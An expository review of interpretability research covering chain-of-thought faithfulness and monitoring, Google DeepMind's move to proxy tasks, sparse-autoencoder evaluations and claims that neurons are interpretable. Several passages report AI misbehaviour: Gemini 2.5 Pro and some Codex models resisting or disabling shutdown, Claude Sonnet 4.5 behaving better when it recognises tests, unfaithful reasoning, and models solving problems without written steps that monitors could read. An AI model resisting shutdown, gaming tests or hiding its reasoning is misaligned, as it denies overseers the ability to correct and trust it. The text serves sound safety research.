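Zaman and Srivastava's most useful experiment asks how a hint that the model never mentions gets from the prompt to the answer. It might act directly, with the CoT as mere accompaniment, or it might change the CoT, which then changes the answer. To separate the two, they mixed prompts and CoTs from different runs. Let $x$ be the question and $x_h$ the question with the hint, and let $c$ and $c_h$ now stand for the CoTs that the model wrote for each. If $p$ is the probability of the hinted answer, then

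$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

both averaged over the questions. For the indirect effect, the model sees the question without the hint but with the CoT it had written under the hint's influence. With invented numbers, suppose $p$ is 0.05 with neither, 0.25 when only the hint is present and 0.35 when only the altered CoT is present. The direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.30, so the hint does more of its work through the CoT.

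With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on every set of questions. The direct effect was usually larger than the indirect effect with metadata and usually smaller with black squares. For Qwen-3-32B with metadata, the indirect effect was negative, meaning the altered CoT made the hinted answer less likely.

This is good evidence against the idea that CoT is always an afterthought, but it doesn't show that the CoT accurately reports the hint's influence. A model could respond to the professor's opinion by writing a one-sided argument for the professor's option, and that argument could then raise the probability of that option. The indirect effect would be large, but the reader would still be misled about why the model argued that way.

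Other measures have the same limitation. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats reasoning as faithful when the prompt influences the answer through the CoT, and uses gradients to compare how much the answer depends on the prompt and on the CoT. The measure needs no invented hints, so researchers can apply it to any task, and it can detect a hint that bypasses the CoT. But if a black-squares hint worked mainly through the CoT, the reasoning could score well even though it never mentions a square.

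In their November revision, Barez and colleagues reply to Zaman and Srivastava in a single sentence. They accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness but consider any notable amount of it dangerous. They also point out that a CoT that mentions every hint may still leave out other causes. Both groups want several kinds of test, and Zaman and Srivastava say they do not claim that all CoTs are faithful. In practice, the two groups disagree about how much a reader should infer when a CoT leaves something out.

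### What an incomplete chain can still show

An incomplete CoT can be strong evidence about what it contains but weak evidence about what it omits. Suppose a model relies on a hint in half of all cases. When it does, its CoT acknowledges the hint 25% of the time, the same rate as Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the hint test. When it doesn't, its CoT contains a false acknowledgement only 1% of the time. An acknowledgement then raises the probability that the model relied on the hint from 50% to 96%, while an omission lowers it only to 43%. The 25% and 1% rates matter most, because if false acknowledgements were common, even an acknowledgement would be uninformative.

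Safety researchers can value CoT without believing that it is complete, because a warning sign is useful even if it appears in only some cases. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, calls CoT a unique opportunity because people can check the reasoning for signs that a system intends to misbehave. Barez and colleagues accept this argument and recommend continuing to use CoT for monitoring. According to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), evaluations have found most frontier models fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and the value of CoT for monitoring depends on training it to be useful for the answer rather than to look a particular way.

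An unfaithful explanation can fail a rejected loan applicant, since the reason that matters may be the one the model left out. Whether such an explanation helps a doctor depends on what the doctor wants to know. Barez and colleagues imagine a model that reaches a diagnosis by copying a similar case from its training data but justifies it with textbook medicine. The doctor can still check this unfaithful justification against the textbook and the patient, but it doesn't help the doctor predict whether the model will be right about the next patient.

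How much a CoT reveals also depends on whether the model needed it. A model can recall a capital city without writing out any steps, so its written reasoning may have no effect on the answer, but in a long calculation the later steps need the results of earlier ones. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well. Barez and colleagues therefore suggest judging CoT task by task.

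However, difficulty alone is not a safe guide. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* found that models often give correct answers after invalid reasoning, and more often on harder problems. Invalid reasoning can still be faithful if the model really reasoned that way. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent relationship between measures of faithfulness and whether the answer was correct. A developer who checks only accuracy would therefore learn little about whether the reasoning was valid or faithful.

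The tasks for which models need CoT are also changing. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute's tests found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models. OpenAI's own researchers found a similar trend from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to the Russian business magazine Инк. A newer model may therefore not need to write out its reasoning on a task where an older model did, so evidence that CoT was faithful on that task has to be gathered again for each model.

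## Google DeepMind's turn away from full reverse-engineering

A model's written reasoning can leave out what decided its answer. One remedy would be to reverse-engineer the whole network, which was the aim of Neel Nanda's mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind until 2025. In December 2025, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up near-complete reverse-engineering as its goal. It would choose problems by their relevance to the safety of advanced AI and measure its progress on proxy tasks, and it urged other researchers to do the same.

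The team was disappointed with the progress that it and others had made on reverse-engineering. When a researcher switches off one component of a network, others often make up for it, so the experiment doesn't show cleanly what the component did. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) always left part of each activation unexplained. Meanwhile, the models had become more rewarding to study because they now did things that safety researchers had previously only predicted, such as behaving differently when they recognised a test.

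The team called reverse-engineering one bet among several and wanted researchers to judge it by what it achieves on practical tasks. It did not say that reverse-engineering was useless or should stop.

### Proxy tasks

The team mainly wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, to turn out well. Nobody can experiment on such systems yet, so the team starts from an intermediate goal, which it calls a North Star, and looks for a task on today's models that would show progress towards it.

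If the North Star is to discover hidden goals in powerful future systems, a proxy task could have one group of researchers train a model to pursue a secret goal and a second group, who don't know the goal, try to find it. Researchers at Anthropic have run this exercise. The DeepMind team considers a proxy task good if success on it would make one more confident of having moved closer to the North Star.

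The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first. In one of its experiments, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved a series of mathematics problems after a warning that it would be shut down before it had finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like an instinct for self-preservation. The researchers investigated by reading its chain-of-thought and did not need to look at its activations. They found that the model seemed confused by two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

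The prediction about the prompt gives this explanation more support than the chain-of-thought alone, but the explanation may not hold for other models. Another group found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt. The method also depends on models writing out their reasoning, and newer models can do more without writing it out.

### What reconstruction scores left open

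The team's main example of research that lacked a proxy task is its own work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. The team had hoped that SAEs would make any activation readable. Since nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses, researchers compared SAEs by how closely each one rebuilt the activations and how few directions it needed.

New designs improved these scores. But in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's influential 2023 paper on SAEs, the team felt it had learned little about whether the method would work. A perfect reconstruction would have been informative but was unrealistic, and nobody knew what researchers could do with a somewhat smaller error. Korznikov and colleagues later showed, in tests on artificial activations, how misleading a good score can be.

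The team learned more, and faster, from trying to use SAEs for a practical task. In March 2025, team members including Smith and Rajamanoharan reported on using them to detect when a user asks a chatbot for help with something harmful. They compared linear probes that use the whole activation vector with probes that use only one or a few SAE features. They expected the SAE probes to cope better with unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features has less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

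The training prompts included harmful requests disguised with "jailbreaks", text designed to get around a model's refusals. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The researchers used 3,850 prompts from other sources for the hardest test, with new jailbreaks and new ways of making harmless requests look harmful.

The linear probe scored an AUROC of 0.999, almost the maximum, on these unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE feature could fit even the training examples. Probes with about 20 features fit them and were nearly perfect on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

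Some of the loss came from information the SAEs failed to reconstruct, which mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts. Training a linear probe on the reconstructed activations instead of the original ones lowered its AUROC by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

Smith and colleagues thought their SAEs might have missed the right concepts, or that "harmful intent" might not be a combination of a few simple concepts. In the second case, even a perfect SAE could lose to a linear probe, and they said they had become less sure that such an SAE should win. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how to detect harmful requests than about whether SAEs find a model's concepts.

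### Probing on 113 datasets

A single task might not suit SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, including Nanda, tried 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether one sentence followed from another. They tested whether a researcher who already had five standard kinds of probe would gain anything by adding SAE probes. For each task, they picked the probe that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. This avoids the common mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting whichever happened to do best on the test data.

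With plenty of clean data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected SAEs to be more useful in difficult conditions, so they also used fewer training examples, made one of the two answers rare, or mislabeled some examples. On average, SAE probes did not meaningfully improve performance in any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, they often did worse than an ordinary linear probe.

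One of the eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room", with training and test data in different languages. The SAE had a feature for mentions of living rooms, but the probe also used seven others, including one for objects and materials used in scientific experiments. Using only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC by 0.024. The extra features had probably matched incidental patterns in the training sentences, a problem that interpretable features were supposed to prevent.

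*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the researchers found a strong baseline that eliminated the advantage. The researchers also suspect that reconstruction scores are a poor guide to performance on practical tasks.

Other researchers got similar results for unlearning, the attempt to remove particular knowledge from a model. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, a 2024 study by Farrell and colleagues found that setting related SAE features to fixed values removed knowledge about biological weapons less effectively than other methods.

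### Steering on AxBench

Steering means changing a model's activations while it generates text, usually by adding a multiple of a chosen direction. SAEs seemed well suited to this because they supply thousands of labeled directions. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other ways of making a model include a given concept in its answers.

They took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models from the published labels of SAE features, so for every concept there was a feature that supposedly stood for it. Each method had to make the model work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model then rated how well the answer included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent English, each from 0 to 2. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

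$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{concept}} + \frac{1}{\text{instruction}} + \frac{1}{\text{fluency}}}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single 0 makes the whole score 0. If someone asks for a poem about autumn and the steered model writes only fluent sentences about baseball, the answer scores 0.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well most of the methods recognise a concept in a text. These are averages over the two models:

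| Method | Recognising a concept (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |

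Prompting, which here means putting an instruction to include the concept before the user's request, steered best. On the larger model it scored about 1.07, while SAEs scored about 0.17. Difference in means, one of the simplest methods that use activations, finds a direction by averaging the activations for texts with the concept and subtracting the average for texts without it. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction from labelled examples for both detecting a concept and steering toward it. Its results show that steering by a single direction can come much closer to fine-tuning than SAEs did.

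Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain part of the SAEs' result. When they ignored the published labels and used labelled examples to choose the feature that best recognised each concept, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the 0.914 of a classifier that only counts words. But the steering score did not improve, so a feature that recognises a concept well may still be poor at steering a model towards it.

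Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut AxBench in *Steering LLMs?*. They matched SAE features with the tags users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, and kept up to 50 of the best matches from each forum. With these labels, steering on several forums was about as good as AxBench's result for LoRA, though still worse than prompting.

The comparison with LoRA favours the SAEs because Jørgensen and Hansen selected concepts for which the SAE had a well-matched feature, while the LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts, perhaps because they were simpler, so LoRA might have too. The study does show that some SAE features have the effects their labels suggest, even when researchers choose the features only by when they are active. But this is little help to someone who wants a model to write about a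 particular subject if the SAE has no good feature for that subject.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

In all these tasks, the researchers already knew what to look for, which gave the other methods an advantage. A linear probe needs examples of harmful requests, and a prompt has to name baseball. SAEs need neither, and most of their successes came when researchers did not yet know what they would find.

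While preparing their experiment, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best SAE features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this and similar differences before training the final probes, so the SAEs contributed to the near-perfect score of the linear probe that outperformed them. They doubted they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone. Kantamneni and colleagues, however, found such flaws without SAEs, by looking at the texts to which a linear probe responded most strongly.

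Google DeepMind also credits SAEs with the discovery that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing. Two researchers working with the team were studying why models make up facts, and they found some features that were active for familiar names and others for unfamiliar ones. Changing these features could make the model make up an answer when it would otherwise have declined to answer, or refuse a simple question. SAEs also helped researchers find the secret goal in Anthropic's exercise, though some solutions amounted to an elaborate text search, which would be less useful on a model whose training data contained no obvious clues.

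The team concluded that SAEs are good for discovery, but that researchers who already have a definite question do better to build a dataset for it. It reduced its research on SAEs because it thought the benefits were too small for the effort the field was putting in. The experiments support this judgement about priorities better than they would support a claim that SAEs don't work. Most of them used the same family of SAEs, Gemma Scope, so a better kind could change the results.

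### When a proxy task misleads

In Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in them. When researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

Nanda's team presents this work as a good example of its approach. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, SAEs did no better, and the researchers understood very little of what was happening in the model. But by the team's own account, the work began with a question from Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, not with a proxy task. The group had wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards believing it was in real use. Lindsey finds tasks helpful for checking an insight, but not for reaching it. Nanda's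 team replies that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, so others would be unwise to work as freely.

The example also shows that proxy tasks can be hard to interpret. The subtracted direction might have contained something related to misbehaviour, and removing it could then have caused the 8%. The team thinks this is unlikely but says researchers have to check for it.

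A more general danger is that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target (Goodhart's law). The team gives the example of a lie detector that only detects when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could do perfectly on a benchmark made of such cases and miss a model that deceives people strategically. The team's remedy is to keep looking for ways in which the proxy and the real goal could diverge, and to change the task when they do.

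Critics in 2026 thought this was too weak for a problem central to the proposal. The real goal concerns future models, so researchers can't check their scores against the outcome they care about. They might work for months to improve a score before noticing that it no longer measures anything important.

Another criticism was that proxy tasks favour methods that require no understanding. Research on a model's internals is slow and needs special tools, but on a proxy task it has to compete with prompts and fine-tuning. If interpretability researchers keep only the methods that score best, they may end up with ones that improve a score without explaining anything. One critic cited natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in words. They may be useful for monitoring, but nobody can trace which part of an activation produced which part of the description, and the description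 may include information that is not in the activation.

Google DeepMind had anticipated part of this objection, noting that a proxy task can test understanding directly, for example by having researchers predict the effect of an intervention before they try it. This reply works for projects that aim to explain something. But the team also says that most safety-relevant contributions today are methods rather than explanations, because findings about current models may not apply to later ones. For those projects, the critics are right that proxy tasks don't reward understanding itself. That is a loss only if methods that nobody understands eventually stop working.

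### Whether full understanding can arrive in time

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, rejected the aim of full reverse-engineering seven months before DeepMind's announcement. They regard a language model as a complex system like the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. The parameters of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might fill a paragraph. They argue that if a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, the model itself could be far smaller. A short explanation would also leave out rare cases, where the dangers often are.

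This is a good argument against the idea that a paragraph could replace the model, but a weaker one against a long explanation that people consult in parts, as biologists do with what they know about cells. Potts, who co-wrote AxBench, made a related point to sceptics in August 2025, arguing that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built.

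Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that the field's exciting methods have disappointed one after another. In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, researchers took months to find a group of components involved in one task, and those components performed less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns on such work "roughly nonexistent", which is hard to reconcile with the discoveries made using SAEs. They also say that Google DeepMind deprioritized mechanistic interpretability as a whole in March 2025, but it deprioritized only basic research on SAEs.

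They prefer to start from patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop. On AxBench, linear artificial tomography, a method from that research, steered slightly worse than SAEs. Difference in means, which also uses whole patterns of activity, did better than SAEs but far worse than prompting. AxBench's results therefore count against SAEs but give only limited support to representation engineering.

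Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was at the other extreme in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that he called for more mechanistic work and was optimistic about an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. The comparison suggests why this would be valuable, since developers could examine a model for hidden faults as doctors examine a patient without symptoms. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that a real MRI scan shows which regions of a brain are active but cannot trace a thought neuron by neuron, so the comparison suits their own approach better.

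Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defended the goal of full reverse-engineering on 5 December 2025 in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking only for himself. He compares indirect methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, where each experiment gives a small and possibly misleading clue. He likens full understanding to using a debugger, which lets a programmer look at everything the program is doing and quickly exposes assumptions they didn't know they were making. Gao also argues that people who know why a safety method works can better judge whether it will work on the next model. This answers the DeepMind team's worry that findings about today's models will not last, since a method without an explanation may not last either.

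Gao points to circuits as evidence of progress. In 2022 researchers explained how a small model completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the feed-forward layers. Gao and colleagues have since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand such a circuit in a day. But they trained new models to have sparse connections, so the comparison favours the newer work, as Gao partly concedes. Gao hopes the method will extend to existing models and eventually to one as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

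Gao also disputes that the ambitious programme lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with those that an explanation predicts and measure how much worse the model performs. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures of this kind, so researchers have to use weaker measures and raise the standard gradually. They still have to establish that a better score on a weaker measure brings full understanding closer, which is the difficulty Nanda's team had with SAEs.

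A commenter on Gao's essay doubted that full understanding is possible, even when studying one question at a time. Being certain of an answer would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network undermines it, which would still mean understanding the whole network. If the aim is only to be more confident than before, the commenter saw little reason to call it ambitious. That seems hasty, because there is a large difference between a circuit that explains most of a behaviour and a steering direction that nobody can explain, even if neither offers certainty.

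Much of this disagreement is about time. Nanda's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives special weight to the possibility that AGI will arrive in two to five years, which from 2025 means 2027 to 2030. Amodei forecasts an "MRI" between 2030 and 2035, so even if he is right about interpretability, the understanding could come too late in the cases that worry the team most. Another commenter on Gao's essay thought the ambitious programme might still succeed in time, because AGI could take longer and AI systems may do much of the research.

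### What the research is for

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same forecast. Potts wanted interpretability to help make AI safe, but in August 2025 could not name a clear success. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users too much, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the training and the instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible for the flattery. If their livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make it misbehave, and would treat interpretability as a longer-term effort.

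The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closer to the success that Potts found lacking, since it exposed a problem that the behavioural tests had hidden. But Potts drew the opposite conclusion to Nanda's team and advised the field to diversify away from AI safety, partly because understanding models could improve them and help linguistics and cognitive science. An explanation that arrives after AGI could still be valuable for these purposes.

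*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) responded directly to the announcement at a workshop on mechanistic interpretability in December 2025. Bau identifies three purposes for interpretability research. The adversarial purpose is to detect when a model's output differs from what it represents internally, as a lie detector would, and Bau expects the pragmatic approach to produce more work here. Empowerment, which Bau considers most important, means using interpretability to teach people what AI systems have learned, so that people continue to understand the world. The scientific purpose is to study what thinking is by taking apart AI, a second example of intelligence besides the human one.

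Bau defends the scientific purpose with the story of Galileo. Around 1600 the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, made lenses for spectacles, which were useful. In 1609 Galileo used Murano glass to build a telescope and showed the Venetian Senate that it could reveal ships long before the naked eye could. The senators saw its military value and doubled his salary. Galileo then pointed the telescope at the sky, for no practical reason, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

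The story shows that a useful instrument can lead to discoveries its makers didn't plan, but not how often this happens. Nanda's team accepts that undirected research sometimes produces the greatest breakthroughs, and some of its members want more of it. But the team claims that too many interpretability researchers already work this way, because they enjoy it. It advises them to explore for about two weeks and then look for a task that tests what they have found, though they may decide to continue exploring.

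A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, because he had long thought about whether the Earth moves around the Sun. Bau agreed and added this to the text. Galileo therefore explored freely, but with an important question in mind. Nanda's team also recommends this approach, though the team might have wanted results sooner.

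## The claim that most neurons have one main job

Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had helped establish that view, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was mostly mistaken. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of what the essay calls "neuron poles" in a modern language model have one main job. If so, researchers could study a network's own parts without first training a second network to untangle them.

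### Why researchers gave up on single neurons

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. In the best-known example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The researchers who studied InceptionV1 knew that such neurons were an obstacle. *Curve Detectors*, from the same project, accepts that not every neuron is meaningful, but says that if every neuron were, there would be a path to reverse-engineering the whole network. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding" and used SAEs instead.

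The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a pattern of activity across several of them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. Activations of 0.5 and 0 mean "dog", and activations of 1 and 0.5 mean "apple". If 0.5 and 0.5 meant "heart", an input containing both a dog and a heart would produce 1 and 0.5, which the network couldn't distinguish from an apple.

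Such collisions do little harm if the concepts rarely occur together. A network short of space should therefore combine unrelated concepts in the same neuron, and there may be many almost equally good ways to do it. Knowing that a neuron responds to cats would then tell us nothing about what else it responds to.

Some experiments supported this theory. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes an attempt to build language models that penalise superposition. The penalty made the models perform worse. An extra normalisation step restored their performance, but Anthropic's researchers suspected that it did so partly by allowing superposition again through the smaller activations.

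### A second look at the cat-and-car neuron

Cammarata looked at the cat and car images again for a single feature they might share and found a V shape, which appears in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share.

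A common feature is easy to find in hindsight. In *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic Hyperdimensional essay about Cammarata's work, Dean Ball of OpenAI invents a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, then reveals that Italy makes or grows them all. A clever reader could probably find a link between the items on almost any list. In the experiment on BERT by Bolukbasi and colleagues, annotators found patterns in most random mixtures of neurons. The V shape is more convincing because it predicts responses that "cats and cars" does not, such as the response to the pool table.

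Cammarata also withdraws the example that introduced superposition in 2020. A car detector in InceptionV1 seemed to spread its signal over several dog-detecting neurons, as if the network were storing the car signal there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" as an alternative to superposition, in which a neuron adds related functions to its original one during training. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy". It later came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it had two unrelated jobs. In another case, quoted on the blog thezvi, a neuron responded to "pr", to some Bengali text and to encoded web addresses.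 When decoded, the addresses contained words with "pr".

The two theories make different predictions about small networks. If superposition is right, each neuron in a smaller network should respond to more unrelated things. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the small ones represented broader concepts instead. For example, a small network had one neuron for all cars, while a larger one had neurons for particular kinds. Cammarata judged 99 to 100% of neurons in the last layer of the improved network easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

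This is the essay's best evidence, because the result could have contradicted its claim. It still relies on Cammarata's judgement of which things are related. The evidence also fits the essay's title poorly, since the last layer became clean only after Cammarata changed the architecture. The essay responds that newer networks already include such changes, which engineers made for other reasons.

Even if every neuron had one job, some concepts might have no neuron of their own. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the early layers of the same network and found detectors for curves at angles that no single neuron seemed to cover. A researcher could correctly describe every neuron in those layers and still miss these detectors. Cammarata's audits count how many neurons have a clear job, so they don't measure how much of what the network represents lies in combinations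 of neurons.

### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. These estimates come from preliminary audits, and the 90% figure attracted the most attention.

A pole is one side of a neuron, either its positive or its negative activations. Most recent language models use a type of neuron that can be strongly active in both directions. It computes

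$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

and adds $a\,w$ to the running vector that passes through the layers. Here $x$ is the neuron's input, and $g$, $u$ and $w$ are vectors it learned in training. The function SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero, so the first factor works as a gate. When the gate is open, the sign of $u \cdot x$ decides whether the neuron adds a multiple of $w$ or subtracts one.

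Treating the poles separately is reasonable, because adding $w$ and subtracting it have opposite effects on later layers, but it raises the score. Suppose 100 neurons have 200 poles, and 180 of those poles have one main job. The other 20 poles belong to between 10 and 20 neurons, so 80 to 90 neurons have one main job at each pole. Many of those neurons may have unrelated jobs at their two poles. If all of them did, no neuron would have a single job, even though 90% of poles would.

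For comparison, Cammarata cites a 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata had started. It studied GPT-2 XL, a much older model with 307,200 neurons, and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata has since returned to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning.

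| Audit | Model | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons whose written descriptions predicted their activations well | 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons with one main meaning | about 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Poles with one main job | about 90% |

Chance in the choice of neurons explains almost none of the difference. For a share $p$ in a random sample of $n$ neurons, the 95% margin of error is

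$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 0.04$$

so the true share under Cammarata's criterion is probably between 66% and 74%. At the 2023 rate, a sample of 500 would contain eight or nine interpretable neurons, and Cammarata counted about 350.

GPT-2 XL has not changed since 2023, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from how people measured it. The choice of unit is unlikely to be the reason, because the model's neurons have an older design whose activations hardly go below zero, so only one pole of each neuron matters. The remaining possible explanations are the tools and the criterion.

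Better tools would be progress. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for the *Titanic* that seemed to have unrelated jobs. It was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", but the tool had examined only earlier words. An AI system that can test possible explanations like this one will find some that the 2023 tools missed.

The criterion also became easier to meet. In 2023 GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron and then used it to predict how active the neuron would be on each token. A neuron with one main job can fail that test if its description is vague or its weaker activations follow another pattern. Cammarata says the score depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. The *Titanic* neuron also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to hats with his slogan. Considering only strong activations, in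 small samples, Cammarata puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%.

To separate the two causes, researchers could score the same 500 neurons four times, using the old and the new tools under both the old and the new criterion. The 1.7% and the 70% are only two of those four results. A much higher score with the new tools under the old criterion would be clear evidence of progress in explaining neurons. Cammarata puts little weight on any single score but included one because early readers of the essay felt lost without it.

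### Excitement and doubt

Some of the warmest reactions came from OpenAI. Ball called the day of publication possibly one of the most important in the history of deep learning, and an employee who posts as "roon" thought people might remember it as "a major moment in scientific history". Interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. One observer quoted on the blog thezvi described a social media feed split evenly between OpenAI staff from outside the field, who were celebrating the essay, and interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, who thought it was merely fine. The blog itself calls the work solid but overstated in places, and warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not comparable.

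Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Nanda thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a neuron with a single meaning, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

The "iy" neuron shows why Cammarata and Nanda can disagree without disputing any fact. The neuron's history makes the link between "iy" and "do it yourself" understandable. But a developer who had labelled the neuron "the letters iy" would not expect it to respond to "do it yourself", and would need a longer label that lists the offshoots. Nanda's objection is therefore strong against the percentage, but weaker against Cammarata's more basic claim that the things a neuron responds to are connected. If that claim is right, the list would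 be much easier to find and remember than an arbitrary one.

Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. But some evidence for neurons was older than the essay. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) found that describing how a model does a task takes no more neurons than SAE features. On one task, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. Arora and Wu had also worked on AxBench, where SAEs did badly at steering.

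### The technical paper

Cammarata had promised a technical companion to the essay, and Goodfire published it on 10 November. The paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer model than the one audited in the essay. Cammarata is one of its five authors, so it is not an independent replication. It also doesn't recheck the 90% figure, because it uses a different model and different measures.

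Tigges and colleagues study what a neuron does rather than what it means. They trace which earlier neurons activate it and which later ones use its output, and they group the cases into "modes". A neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare second mode for "tornado". Most neurons have one mode, or one that matters far more than the rest. They acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

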